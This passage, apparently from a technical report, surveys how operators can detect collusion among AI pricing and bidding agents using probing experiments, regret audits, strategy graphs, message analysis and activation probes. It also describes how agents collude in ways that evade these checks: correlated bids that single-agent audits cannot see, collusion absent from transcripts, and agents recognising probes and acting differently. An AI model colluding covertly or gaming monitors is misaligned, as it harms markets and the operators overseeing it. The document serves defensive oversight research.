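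The passive estimators described earlier avoid this problem if the agents' inputs keep changing. If the inputs don't change by themselves, the operator can probe the agents by changing one agent's incentives or inputs and recording which others respond.

### Adding a random input

Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing*, work out when probing can recover the network of a linear-quadratic game. Their players best-respond to the previous round, so a_{t+1} = b + Ha_t, where H is the effective matrix. (They assume that players care only about their own payoffs, which makes H the same as the interaction matrix.) The operator then adds an input:

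a_{t+1} = b + Ha_t + Su_t

Here u_t lists the probes in round t, and S is a table with a 1 on the diagonal for each agent the operator can probe and zeros elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, the operator of an electricity programme offers selected households temporary rebates to learn how one household's consumption affects another's.

The operator doesn't always have to probe every agent. In the earlier line of three agents, probing only agent 1 is enough, because its changes reach agent 2 one round later and agent 3 the round after that. Probing only agent 2 fails because agents 1 and 3 react identically, so the operator can't tell which of them agent 2 is responding to.

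The general requirement, called controllability, is that the matrix [λI − H, S] has rank N for every complex number λ, where N is the number of agents. This means the probes can produce every possible pattern of actions, either directly or through the ties. An agent that responds to nobody will move only if the operator probes it directly, so an operator who expects most agents to work alone must be able to probe nearly all of them.

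Xin and colleagues also give a weaker condition for cases without noise, that [λI − H, b, S] has rank at least N − 1. A well-chosen starting point can then supply the missing variation. But including b is justified only if the operator knows b, and Xin and colleagues describe it as unknown. Suppose three agents have no ties and b = 1 each, and the operator probes only agent 1. The weaker condition holds, but the actions of agents 2 and 3 stop changing after the first round. The operator sees only two combinations of those actions, too few to find agent 1's marginal benefit and its responses to both agents. The paper's later theorems require full controllability, so this problem doesn't affect them.

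### Probes that fade

Random probes that never shrank would keep the agents' actions from settling, so Xin and colleagues shrink them over time. The probe in round t is a standard normal random number divided by t^(ε/2), where ε is a small positive number. If there is no noise and ε is below 1/(N + 1), the operator can recover H exactly after a finite number of rounds, and the actions still converge to the Nash equilibrium. The calculation uses changes in actions from one round to the next, which cancels the unknown b.

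When the agents' decisions are noisy, the probes must fade even more slowly, with ε below 1/(3(N + 2)). For six agents that limit is about 0.042, and Xin and colleagues use 0.03 in their simulation. With ε at 0.03, the probes in round 1,000 are still 90% of their original size, and they would take about 10²⁰ rounds to shrink by half. Since these probes are practically permanent, an operator would do better to probe for a fixed period and then stop.

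With noisy decisions, the estimator works as follows:

1. Subtract each agent's known probe from its next action. Regress what remains on a constant and on all the agents' previous actions. The constant estimates b, and the coefficients estimate H.
2. Run the regression again with a penalty on non-zero coefficients. Make the penalty heaviest for coefficients that were close to zero in the first regression.
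3. Declare a link wherever the new coefficient is not zero.

Xin and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true H, and that the declared links are exactly right after some finite number of rounds. The operator cannot determine from the theorem how many rounds that takes.

The test used six simulated players with 11 links, whose strengths ranged from 0.09 to 0.18. Ordinary least squares gave 27 links, while the sparse estimator gave the correct 11. This comparison favors the sparse estimator, because least squares counted any coefficient above 0.001 as a link. The standard deviation was 0.03 for the noise and about 1 for the probes, so after 100 rounds a typical least-squares error would be about 0.003, three times the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.05 would probably have given the right network without the second regression.

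The conditions were also favourable, since every player could be probed, the noise was small, and no AI agents took part. Noise varies the actions, so if it were independent from round to round, an observer could eventually infer the network even from a passive log. This would take roughly a thousand times as many rounds as probing if the noise were as small as in the simulation, but only twice as many if it were as large as the probes.

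### A protocol for AI agents

An operator can run a simpler version that changes one agent's input at a time:

1. **Choose an agent and an input that enters only its own payoff.** This could be a pricing agent's unit cost, a bidder's budget, or the size of the job given to an agent that requests compute. Make sure the other agents can't see the change.
2. **Choose a high and a low value within the agent's normal range.** Divide the test into pairs of time blocks, each long enough for reactions to die out, and toss a coin to decide which block in each pair gets the high value.
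3. **Hold the other agents' inputs fixed.** Freeze prompts, model versions and tools as well.
4. **Record every agent's action.** Leave out the start of each block, when the agents are still adjusting.
5. **Subtract each agent's average action in the low blocks from its average in the high blocks.** This difference is its response.
6. **Shuffle the schedule.** Toss the coins again on paper a thousand times, recalculate the differences each time, and see how often they are as large as the real one.
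7. **Repeat with the next agent.**

Dividing the responses to one agent's probe by the size of the input change gives one column of Π, the table of total effects. After probing every agent, the operator can invert Π to find H, as in the third section.

Suppose agent 2 raises its price by 0.24 when agent 1's cost rises by one unit, and agent 2's average price otherwise varies independently across blocks with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 blocks, split evenly between high and low cost, the estimated price difference has a standard error of 0.1, so the response is 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the operator changes the cost by only half a unit, the response is half as large, and 400 blocks are needed to keep it 2.4 standard errors from zero.

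Randomising every agent's input independently at once is faster, because each block then provides information about all the agents. But it disturbs the deployment more and depends more on responses adding up as the linear model assumes.

The protocol is also useful for agents that are supposed to work alone. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI could have delayed the start of randomly chosen agents. If the other agents' activity had then changed, this would have suggested that the delayed agents influenced them, provided the change wasn't due to the delay freeing computing capacity.

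### Why randomisation rules out common shocks

A coin toss decides which blocks are high and which are low, so a news report, software update or shared base model is no more likely to move the agents in high blocks than in low ones. Such causes may still move all the agents at once, which adds noise but doesn't create a false response on average. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, make the same argument about experiments on people. Shuffling the schedule gives a valid test even when the agents' actions are correlated, because it leaves the recorded actions unchanged.

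Even when the probe is randomised, it can affect the other agents through other paths. A larger job for agent 1 might slow down a server that agent 2 also uses. Time trends can also distort the results, so the protocol puts a high and a low block next to each other. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (2025) argues that randomised treatments reveal something about hidden channels of influence even when nobody recovers the network, but warns that strong trends can undermine its method.

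The response also doesn't reveal the agent's intent. An honest competitor would raise its price by 0.24 in the example above, and the previous section showed that a payoff tie and a weight on another agent's payoff can produce the same response. To learn how the influence travels, the operator can also randomise the relationship between the agents, another design that Taylor and Eckles describe. If agent 2 responds only when a private message channel is open, the channel carries the influence, though the messages might still be about something the operator permits.

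### Forcing one agent to change its price

A change in cost can fail to reveal the strongest collusion. Two sellers with linear demand that maximise their joint profit don't respond to each other's costs, as the third section showed. They do respond to each other's prices, so the operator can override one seller's price instead. In the earlier market, where a competing seller raises its price by 0.4 for each unit its rival adds, seller 2 would respond as follows:

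| | Seller 1's cost rises by 1 | Operator raises seller 1's price by 1, with its cost unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The sellers compete | +0.24 | +0.40 |
| They maximise joint profit | 0 | +0.80 |
| They have no ties | 0 | 0 |

Economists mostly use forced price changes to look for punishment. If the threat of a price war keeps everyone from cutting prices, the log won't contain one. Forcing one agent to cut its price lets the researcher see how the rival reacts.

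In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this test on pairs of Q-learning algorithms. Each learned by trial and error how much long-run profit to expect from each price, given both sellers' previous prices. After prices settled above the competitive level, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price by the most profitable amount for one round, then let it return to its learned strategy.

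The rival's reaction made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, the rival typically cut its price by about 13%, and the algorithm forced to cheat lost 3–4% of its discounted profits. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish cheating.

Later work found similar patterns. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports punishment in every run it retained, so averaging across runs did not create the pattern. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds that agents also punish price cuts in a market where demand varies.

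Lopes de Moraes and De Losso question this interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms and confirmed that a forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. They then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which should have benefited a colluding partner, but the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same resting pattern, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

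They also calculated the best long-term plan against each rival's fixed strategy. This plan raised an algorithm's profits by 17.5% on average, so the rival's reactions deterred a one-round price cut but not a well-planned deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the algorithms never tried the profitable deviations. When the researchers paired algorithms from separate training runs, the average markup over the competitive price fell by 80%, so the learned strategies kept prices high mainly with their original partners.

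Calvano and colleagues thought it unlikely that prices were just returning mechanically to a resting point, because after a small forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further before recovering. But with a learned table of responses, prices can follow almost any path back, so this overshooting is weak evidence of punishment. The reaction to a forced rise isn't conclusive either, since a strategy could punish any departure from the usual prices. Calculating the best long-term plan gives the most convincing evidence, because it directly tests whether cheating is profitable.

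An operator should force price rises as well as cuts, and try changes that last several rounds. The result may depend on the kind of algorithm. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), agents raised their prices by 0.099 after a rival made a sustained increase of two steps on the price scale, and lowered them by 0.057 after a sustained cut of two steps. A seller that only best-responds would also follow its rival in both directions, so the operator needs to know how large that seller's response would be.

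### Copying a market of language models

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, adapt the test to language models and compare each response with an innocent one. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, notes and random seeds, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round. If both agents were charging 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. Common shocks are identical in the two markets, so they can't explain the difference.

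The researchers first compared two copies without forcing a cut in either. The copies gave the same answers in 94–98% of calls to models on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23–45% of calls through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't reliably reproduce random choices. These mismatches add noise to the OpenAI results but don't bias them.

A seller maximizing only its current profit would match 29–44% of a price cut in this market, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response and check whether the cut is profitable. Of nine language-model pricing agents that were not told to punish price cuts, only GPT-5.2 did. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing current profit would have matched 37% of it. But GPT-5.2's prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions.

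Their most useful result for an operator comes from two versions of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They trained one against a rival that copied its last price and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. When they paired each version with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an operator could not have told them apart from logs of their normal prices. They then forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10%. In the first pair, the other agent didn't respond and the cut was profitable, while in the second, the other agent matched it in full and the cut lost money. The second pair's result was fragile, however, appearing in only four of nine training runs.

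Tran and Yu also found that a short-sighted agent, which has no reason to protect future profits, responded positively to a rival's previous price. Fish and colleagues had considered the same kind of response consistent with punishment, so this finding supports the earlier warning about that evidence.

An operator can change an agent's memory as well as its price. Fish and colleagues reset their simulations to an earlier round, replaced one agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The agent then set higher prices. They were studying that agent's own behaviour, but an operator could make the same change and watch the other agents.

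A one-round cut can miss a strategy that punishes only large or repeated cuts. The operator must also be able to copy the market. Tran and Yu suggest using a replica or comparing similar markets instead, though the comparison would be less precise.

### Games designed to reveal coalitions

All these tests require the operator to work out how the agents' ordinary payoffs depend on one another. Xu, Feng and Fang (2024), in *Deviate or Not*, avoid this by letting a platform design the payoffs. In each round, the platform presents a game, specifies an action for every agent, and then observes whether each agent would rather do something else.

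The basic game involves two agents, i and j. If j keeps its specified action, neither gains or loses anything. If j deviates, it loses 1 and i gains 2. A selfish agent has no reason to deviate. If the two belong to the same coalition and share their rewards, j deviates because doing so gains them 1 together.

The platform can combine many of these games in one round. First it lets each agent help any agent with a lower number. An agent that deviates must have a partner among those lower-numbered agents, so the platform splits them in half and tests one half in the next round. Suppose the coalitions are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In the first round, agents 3 and 4 deviate. In the second, both can help only agent 1, and only agent 4 deviates. Agent 4's partner is therefore agent 1, and agent 3's partner must be agent 2.

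This method finds every coalition among n agents in at most log₂ n + 2 rounds, or 11 rounds for 1,000 agents. Xu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. The method in the earlier *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (2023) needed a number of rounds proportional to n log n, because the platform learned only whether the specified actions formed a Nash equilibrium, not which agents would deviate.

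A real platform may be unable to offer arbitrary games, so Xu and colleagues also design a test that uses only auctions. The platform sets a separate minimum price for each bidder. One agent values the item at 1 but faces a minimum price of 1, so it can't profit from buying. Another has no use for the item but could get it for free. The second agent has a reason to bid only if it can pass the item to a partner. This test takes at most (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where n is the number of agents and c is the size of the largest coalition. For 50 agents and a largest coalition of five, that is about 40 rounds.

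These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each agent belongs to exactly one coalition (possibly just itself), the coalitions never change, members share all their rewards, and every coalition best-responds perfectly. The platform must also observe every agent's decision without error. Xu and colleagues prove theorems about such agents and don't test language models.

The basic game could miss partial collusion. An agent that puts a weight of κ on its partner's payoff deviates only if 2κ is greater than 1, so a weight of 0.4 would go unnoticed. The platform could repeat the game with a larger benefit to the partner. If the benefit were 10 instead of 2, any weight above 0.1 would make the agent deviate. By varying the benefit, the platform could estimate κ without knowing the agents' ordinary payoffs, which were the main obstacle in the previous section.

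Language models could also cause the opposite error. A model that tends to help everyone would deviate whenever it could help another agent, and the method would put all such agents in one large coalition. The operator should therefore include some partners that could not be in the coalition. The test also requires agents to act on the rewards it offers. A pricing agent instructed to maximise its firm's profit may ignore points from an unrelated game.

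### Planting a coalition with known members

Before relying on any of these tests, an operator should try them on a coalition whose members it knows. In a copy of the deployment, the operator might instruct five of 50 agents to maximise their combined profit, while leaving the other 45 unchanged. Analysts who don't know which five were chosen then run the protocol. The operator also needs copies without a coalition, to count false alarms.

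If the analysts find the coalition in 16 of 20 copies, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If they raise no false alarms in 20 clean copies, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. Testing coalitions of different sizes and strengths would show how weak a coalition has to be before the test misses it.

Tran and Yu's checks include agents instructed to punish. One such agent, a Qwen3-8B pricing agent, responded to a forced price cut with one 1.72 times as large, and the test detected this easily. In their trading market, the test found no significant response from instructed agents that could see only the total volume of orders. A failure like this may mean that the test is too weak or that the agents didn't follow their instructions, so the operator should check the instructed agents' behaviour separately.

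Planted coalitions may also be easier to detect than real ones. The instructed pricing agent responded much more strongly than the Qwen3-0.6B agents that had learned to match cuts during training. A test calibrated only on agents that follow explicit instructions to collude would overestimate how often it detects the weaker coordination that agents learn by themselves.

### Costs, side effects and recognition

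Probing costs money because it makes agents act on incentives the operator would not otherwise have chosen. Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference*, study how this loss grows when a platform must learn a network through experiments. In their model, each unit's outcome depends on its own treatment and its neighbours'. If the platform treats one unit at a time, the loss in outcomes is at most proportional to n² log T, where n is the number of units and T is the number of rounds. No consistently successful method can keep the loss below an amount proportional to n log T. Doubling the number of agents therefore roughly doubles the minimum loss and may quadruple the loss from probing them one by one.

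Gleich and colleagues reduce the loss by choosing treatments likely to produce good outcomes while still learning about the network. An operator can also save money by probing only suspected agents, or by stopping once a response is clear. If the operator plans to stop early, the statistical test has to allow for repeated checks.

Probes can also disturb the deployment. If two agents have complementary ties of 0.3, raising one agent's marginal benefit by one unit raises its action by 1.1 units, compared with 5.3 units if the ties are 0.9. The operator should start with small probes and set a limit at which the test stops. In a live market, customers pay the altered prices. Taylor and Eckles warn that experiments in networks can harm people outside the treated group.

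Agents that are still learning may learn from the probe. In one of Tran and Yu's training experiments, they replaced a tenth of an agent's responses to undercutting with a price war and updated the agent as if it had chosen the war itself. All four training runs produced agents that started price wars on their own. When they left the forced actions out of the update, the agent did not learn to start price wars. An operator should do the same, or run the test on copies and discard them afterwards.

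The most difficult objection is that capable agents may recognise a probe and behave differently while it lasts. Xu and colleagues leave this case to future work. Small probes within the normal range of variation are harder to notice, but they take longer to give a clear answer. A test with a planted coalition measures this risk only if the coalition's members also try to avoid detection. Finding no response is therefore weaker evidence of innocence when the agents are capable enough to recognise a probe.

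## Checking a suspected coalition with other detectors

A network estimate uses the agents' actions and, where available, their inputs. Other detectors use evidence the estimate leaves out, such as each agent's profit, its responses to hypothetical situations, its messages, or the internal activity of its language model. An operator can use these detectors to check a suspected coalition, and sometimes to find one that left no link in the estimated network.

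### Testing whether an agent could have earned more

Colluding agents pass up profit in the current round. In the earlier example, a colluding pair and an independent pair with a stronger payoff tie acted identically, so no network estimate could tell them apart. An agent's regret, the amount it could have gained by acting differently, does tell them apart, because it is 0.0176 for each colluder and zero for each independent agent.

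*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) develops a regret audit for sellers that builds on one Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed in 2024. The auditor examines one seller at a time. The original audit requires each round's price, the demand at that price, and the probability with which the seller's algorithm chose each possible price. Because the algorithm chooses partly at random, the auditor can estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices.

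The audit measures calibrated regret, the most a seller could have gained by following a rule such as "whenever you charged 1.80, charge 1.60 instead, and whenever you charged 1.70, charge 1.65". A seller with low calibrated regret is close to best-responding, so it passes. A weaker test compares the seller's profit only with what a single fixed price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller manipulates another's learning algorithm into charging high prices in a sizeable share of rounds. Both earn more than they would in equilibrium, but neither would have done better with a fixed price, so both would pass the weaker test.

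The 2024 audit could assess only algorithms that gave every price some chance of being chosen. The 2025 version removes this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, it assumes the worst outcome consistent with the data, so an honest agent that hardly varies its price could fail the audit. Language models also don't output the probabilities of their prices, though an operator could estimate them by sending a model the same prompt many times.

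The audit's result depends heavily on the costs the auditor assumes. In the two-seller market from the pricing experiments, where each unit costs 1, a seller charging 1.80 against a rival at 1.80 could earn about 11% more in that round by cutting its price to 1.61. But if the auditor believed that each unit cost 1.38, a price of 1.80 would appear to be the best response, and the calculated regret would be zero. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers, whose calculated regret was high when the auditor knew their costs precisely and low when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. An operator who pays the agents' bills is better placed to know their costs than an outside regulator.

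With good cost data, a regret audit can help distinguish collusion from ordinary interdependence. But it does not identify the agent's partner, and an incompetent agent will also have high regret.

### Asking what an agent would do next

Some collusive strategies leave no trace in a log because nothing has triggered them. Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for these strategies by querying frozen pricing policies, which have stopped learning, to find what each seller would charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous round. They then draw a strategy graph, in which each pair of prices is a point with an arrow to the pair that would follow it.

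With three possible prices for each of two sellers, the graph has nine points. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine arrows lead directly to the low-price pair, where both sellers charge the low price. In a collusive equilibrium, the high-price pair leads back to itself, and the seven other pairs lead first to the low-price pair, which leads to the high-price pair. The low-price pair is the punishment, and every route back to high prices passes through it. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure this bottleneck by counting how many points have a route through it. The count is one in the competitive example and eight in the collusive one.

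Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms with fifteen prices each, the measure had a correlation of 0.67 with a profit-based index of collusion, so it accounted for about 45% of the index's variation. It worked best among the most patient algorithms, where the correlation was 0.73. Among algorithms with discount factors of 0.5 or less, which rarely colluded, the correlation was never above 0.27.

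The method needs no data on costs or demand, and querying a copy does not disturb the market. But there is no established cutoff for when a bottleneck is suspicious, and an operational constraint could create a bottleneck too. The measures also miss strategies that punish a price cut forever, including the dormant arrangements mentioned earlier, because play never returns to the high price.

An operator cannot build a complete graph for most language-model agents. Two sellers who each choose from fifteen prices have 225 possible histories if they remember one round, but about 10²³⁵ if they remember 100. Language models also vary their answers and respond to their own notes. The operator could instead query a sample of histories. For example, they could compare an agent's answers after its suspected partner cuts its price with the agent's answers after another agent makes the same cut.

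### Why tests of a single agent can miss collusion

Many audits compare one agent's prices with a competitive benchmark. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, propose such a test for pairs of Q-learning sellers. They simulated a million combinations of settings and found one equilibrium, in which neither seller's designer would gain by changing its settings. Prices in this equilibrium were noisy and slightly above the competitive level. The test compares the distribution of each seller's prices with simulated benchmarks and with the other seller's distribution. It rejects the equilibrium hypothesis whenever prices are steady, so the impatient language-model agents that settled at the Nash price in Keppo and colleagues' experiment would fail the test.

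Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove that any test of one agent's history can miss a certain kind of collusion. They consider an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each agent's bid has a part that public information explains and a random part. In the simplest case, the random part for agent i in round t is proportional to

√ρ z_t + √(1 − ρ) e_it

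Here z_t is a random number that all the colluders share, e_it is the agent's own random number, and ρ is between zero and one. If both numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the sum has variance ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, so it is also standard normal whatever the value of ρ. If the colluders also use a new shared number each round, an agent's history has the same distribution as it would under competition. A test that wrongly flags 5% of competitive agents will flag exactly 5% of these colluders, however long the log is.

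The auditor can see the collusion only by comparing agents, because the random parts of two colluders' bids have a correlation of ρ. This correlation can be profitable because it lowers the average winning bid, so the auctioneer receives less. If two bids are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent but 1/2 when they are always equal. The colluders don't always gain what the auctioneer loses, since an outsider may win more often. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the colluders gained in every case where the outsiders' bids also varied randomly, but they could lose if an outsider always bid the same amount.

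Regret audits may miss this conduct for a different reason. The colluders are not best-responding, so they have some regret, but so do independent agents whose bids vary at random. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the colluders never had more regret than these independent agents, though Xu and colleagues have not proved that this always holds. When it does hold, an audit lenient enough to pass the independent agents would pass the colluders too.

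Network estimates also have trouble here. The shared number is a common shock unrelated to the agents' inputs, so it does not change the total effects in Π. A method that uses only actions might report a link, but it would report the same link if two honest agents reacted similarly to the news. Removing common factors could remove all the evidence.

Some empirical methods for detecting algorithmic collusion look beyond one agent's prices or bids. Calvano and colleagues force price cuts and measure a rival's reaction, and Calder-Wang and Kim's conduct test uses the demand for competing buildings. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that every such method they know of examines one agent's prices or bids in isolation.

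### Whether shared models produce this pattern

Xu and colleagues also looked for such correlations among language models that nobody had told to collude. They used 20 models from 19 developers, gave each model three prompts and had the resulting 60 agents bid on the same artificial orders for 200 rounds. After they removed the effects of the orders' recorded features, agents that shared a model had an average correlation of 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.078. Agents with different models had a correlation of almost exactly zero.

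This result comes from one of five sampling temperatures. At the other four, the interval for agents that shared a model included zero under the same strict analysis. Copies of a model may also respond to the orders in complicated ways that the analysis did not remove. Even if the correlation is real, an operator would need about 1,400 rounds from one pair before a correlation of 0.053 equaled two standard errors. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind the best models of late 2026.

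Their second dataset covers 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. It contains 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. The data show how strongly bids can move together in a real market, though the bidders were not language models. After Xu and colleagues removed pairs known to have the same operator, 5% of the remaining pairs still had correlations above about 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted their bids at similar times lowered that cutoff to 0.50. If the remaining pairs are innocent, a test that flags only 5% of innocent pairs would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81.

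Xu and colleagues describe these thresholds as 20 to 32 times what sampling error alone would require. That comparison assumes 20,000 auctions, but the dataset has 5,408. The ratio is about 6 to 9 when measured against the threshold of 0.088 that they obtained by shuffling the actual data. Their main conclusion still holds, because more data reduces sampling error without making innocent bidders less alike. Among pairs that shared at least 3,000 auctions, increasing the sample from 100 to 3,000 auctions lowered the shuffled benchmark from 0.15 to 0.03, while the observed figure fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

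An operator should therefore compare a suspicious correlation with the correlations between innocent pairs of agents that share the same model and data, rather than with zero. Collusion below the threshold could still go undetected. Xu and colleagues estimate that five colluders with correlations of 0.50 could take 4.6% of the auctioneer's revenue.

### Dependence that pairwise links miss

Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose agent 1 chooses −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and agent 2 acts when agent 1's choice is not zero and does nothing otherwise. Their actions have zero correlation, even though agent 1's choice determines agent 2's. Mutual information, which Bonjour and colleagues proposed as a test for collusion in 2022, measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is 0.92 bits, so it detects the relationship. If the actions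 are jointly normal, mutual information depends only on the correlation, so it adds nothing new. Whatever the distribution, a common shock can produce mutual information as easily as influence between the agents can.

Testing agents in pairs can also miss a group of three. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each toss a coin to decide whether to act, and agent 3 acts only if exactly one of them does. Any two of the actions are independent, but together they determine the third. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) call this synergistic information, because it is available only from several agents together. Redundant information is available from each of several agents, and unique information from only one. Perfectly synchronised copies of an agent provide only redundant information.

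For two agents, the total information about an outcome is the sum of the redundant part, the synergistic part and each agent's unique part. These four parts are unknown and the data give only three equations, so the analyst has to choose a definition of redundancy to solve for them. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the method to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total can keep overshooting, so they do better if they react differently. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. The first used plain instructions, the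 second gave each agent a personality, and the third did that and also told agents to think about what the others might do.

Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One broke the link between agents and their guesses, to test whether agents kept stable roles. The other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the agent's own pattern but disrupted its alignment with the other agents. Groups in all three conditions showed more synergy than the shuffled data. But the guesses of three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error only when agents were told to think about the others. The success rate of these groups did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

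These findings apply to the groups as a population. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the combined result for all groups was highly significant. An operator could not use that test to accuse a particular group. All the agents also received the same feedback, and shifting their guesses in time disrupts the effects of that feedback as well as any coordination. Riedl therefore ran further comparisons with baselines that contained no coordination, and reports that these baselines do not explain the results. The experiment did not study collusion, since the agents were cooperating on their assigned task.

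### Comparing what agents plan with what they do

When agents talk to each other, their messages give the operator another source of evidence. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' messages with their actions in cooperative tasks such as assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. Because the operator defines the group's objective, the operator can calculate how far the outcome falls short of the best one. This calculation adds to network inference, where a link between agents does not show whether anyone was harmed.

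To see whether a suspected coalition benefits, Nakamura and colleagues calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own action. They subtract the coalition's average possible gain from everyone else's. If coalition members could each have gained 0.1 and the others 0.3, the coalition's advantage is 0.2. This measure suits selfish coalitions, but saboteurs who accept losses might have no advantage, so the operator should also check the overall result.

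In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of groups that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. It rose in 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward. A language model that rated the messages for signs of collusion gave clearly higher scores in 2 models without that instruction and in 15 with it.

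Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. The private channel also gave the pair an extra opportunity to communicate, so any change may not be due to secrecy.

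The messages were a poor guide to the actions. Across the models, the correlation between the change in the coalition's advantage and the change in the message rating was slightly negative in both conditions. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose non-collusive actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An agent may fail to coordinate with its partner or have no harmful action available. In the hospital task, for example, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments.

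The method assumes the auditor already knows which agents are in the coalition. The auditor could first identify suspects from a network estimate, then use this method to test whether they benefit in ways that harm the group.

### Reading a model's internal activity

An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in the numbers a language model computes while it writes. (It is unrelated to the probing of incentives in the previous section.) The operator needs access to these numbers, which usually means running the model on its own servers. Unlike a network estimate, a probe doesn't need many rounds of numerical actions, so it could suit agents that mainly produce text and code.

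*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes. The researchers trained probes on committees in which some agents had instructions to collude. They combined the agents' scores for each group and tested the probes on tasks outside the training data. Language models given transcripts of a card game, but no examples, could not recognise the collusion. On the same game, the best method for each of four models had an AUC of at least 0.99.

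No single way of combining the scores was best across all tasks. Taking the highest score works well if one agent stands out, while comparing groups of agents can reveal several weaker signals. The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion arose without instructions. In one of those settings, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive runs, so reading transcripts would not have helped much either.

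*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) argued that these probes mostly detect an instruction to collude rather than a decision to do so. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. Probes trained with the NARCBench method could not tell the colluders from the refusers (AUC 0.46). Their rebuilt version of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

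Including refusers in the training data raised the AUC to 1.00, but removing the instruction from the text the model was processing lowered it to 0.61. The removal also gave the probe unfamiliar inputs, which could explain part of the drop. In three repetitions with other models or tasks, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80, so the probes probably detect something besides the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman found that detection also depends on when the test is run. On their committee task, a simple rule that looked for votes in favour of the colluders' preferred option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Language models that read the discussion had an AUC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the option before the vote, so the models had little to detect.

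Probes seem partly able to detect an agent's decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each decide whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. With the instruction removed, the probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.73. Used as an alarm before the vote, it caught 45% of attempts and flagged 1% of the episodes without collusion. In another test, they trained the collusive goal into the models' weights, so no prompt mentioned it. Probes separated these agents from honest ones with an AUC of 0.995, though the probes may have partly detected other effects of the training.

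A probe that detects only instructions is still useful because an operator will want to know if someone has secretly told an agent to collude, even if the agent refused. But an operator who can read the agent's full prompt can find the instruction there without the probe.

### A worked decision

Suppose an operator runs 50 pricing agents in many small markets. Agents 7 and 12 are the only sellers of one product. Both use the same language model and charge about 1.80 for units that cost 1. The network estimate flags them because their link is 50% stronger than the operator expects from competition alone. In past investigations, one in ten flagged pairs turned out to be colluding.

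The operator should start with checks that use existing records, since they are cheap and can't alert the agents:

1. **Save the logs, prompts, memories and model versions.** Later checks may need an exact copy of the agents.
2. **Estimate the link again on data that played no part in the flag.** If it disappears, stop.
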